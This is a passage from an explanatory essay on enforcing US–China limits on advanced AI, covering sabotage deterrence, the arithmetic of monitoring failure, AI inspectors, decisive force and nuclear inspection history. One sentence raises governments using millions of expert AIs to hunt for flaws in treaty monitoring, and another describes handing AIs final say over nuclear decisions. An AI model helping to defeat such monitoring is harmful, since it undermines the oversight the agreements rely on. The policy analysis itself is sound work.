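*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that even successful physical strikes would delay a rival's advanced AI by roughly one to five years, after which the rival could rebuild. At that rate, holding back a determined government for twenty years would take between four and twenty rounds of attacks on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the standoff they describe "is not meant to persist for decades", so it is better understood as a way to gain time for negotiation than as an alternative to it.

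They also expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, because an open data center is less likely to be attacked by mistake. The weapons cases offer mixed support, and suggest that a threat may encourage openness but that carrying it out may end it. Libya opened its weapons programs to inspectors in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, but Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the strikes of 2025.

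### Could better monitoring make each year safer?

If the yearly risk of a violation succeeding never falls, any limit eventually fails. With five violators who each have a 1% chance of success per year, the chance that a limit lasts a century is under 1%. A limit can hold indefinitely even if the risk never reaches zero, provided it falls fast enough. If the same five violators start at 1% and their chances halve every five years, the chance that none of them ever succeeds is about 68%.

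Some people expect AI to reduce the risk in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine code inside a data center and report only whether it complies. This could avoid the problem of human inspectors learning secrets. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, AI would do little for enforcement when the deal began, but its role would grow. Reliable lie detectors would help most, since a leader who refused the test would need an excuse.

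Nobody has yet built an AI inspector that a rival government would trust, and the deal would be weakest in its early years, when such inspectors would be least ready. Davidson expects cheats to set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring, and wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that "Evidence does not enforce itself". In Plan A's own list of possible failures, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies or leaders persuade themselves to disregard its findings. Similarly, North Korea's plutonium samples and Syria's false declaration gave evidence of cheating that did not lead to effective enforcement.

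Others think only decisive force could make limits last, because rules that depend on consent last only as long as governments consent. One version would give a single government a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would not wait for an American project of this kind to succeed, and might attack it. Plan A leads to another version. Alexander explains that once people were sure AIs were trustworthy, they would give the AIs the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches, so that no leader could start a war or break the agreement. Plan A's proposers disagree with people who call for decisive force mainly about how to get through the years before anyone can be trusted with it.

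Inspection improved after the failure in Iraq, which supports the hope that monitoring gets better with experience. But the yearly risk did not fall steadily, because governments expelled inspectors when they felt threatened or stopped receiving rewards from others. Iraq is also the closest thing to a test of decisive force. Force ended its programs, but outsiders still took years after 1991, and more than a year after the 2003 invasion, to establish what it had. There is no historical precedent for an AI inspector, and nuclear cases provide no evidence on whether a single failure with AI would be final.

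### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Beijing's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to press reports. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments have not agreed on any limits on AI.

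Kokotajlo hopes for closer cooperation than ordinary treaty talks involve. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the American bomb project.
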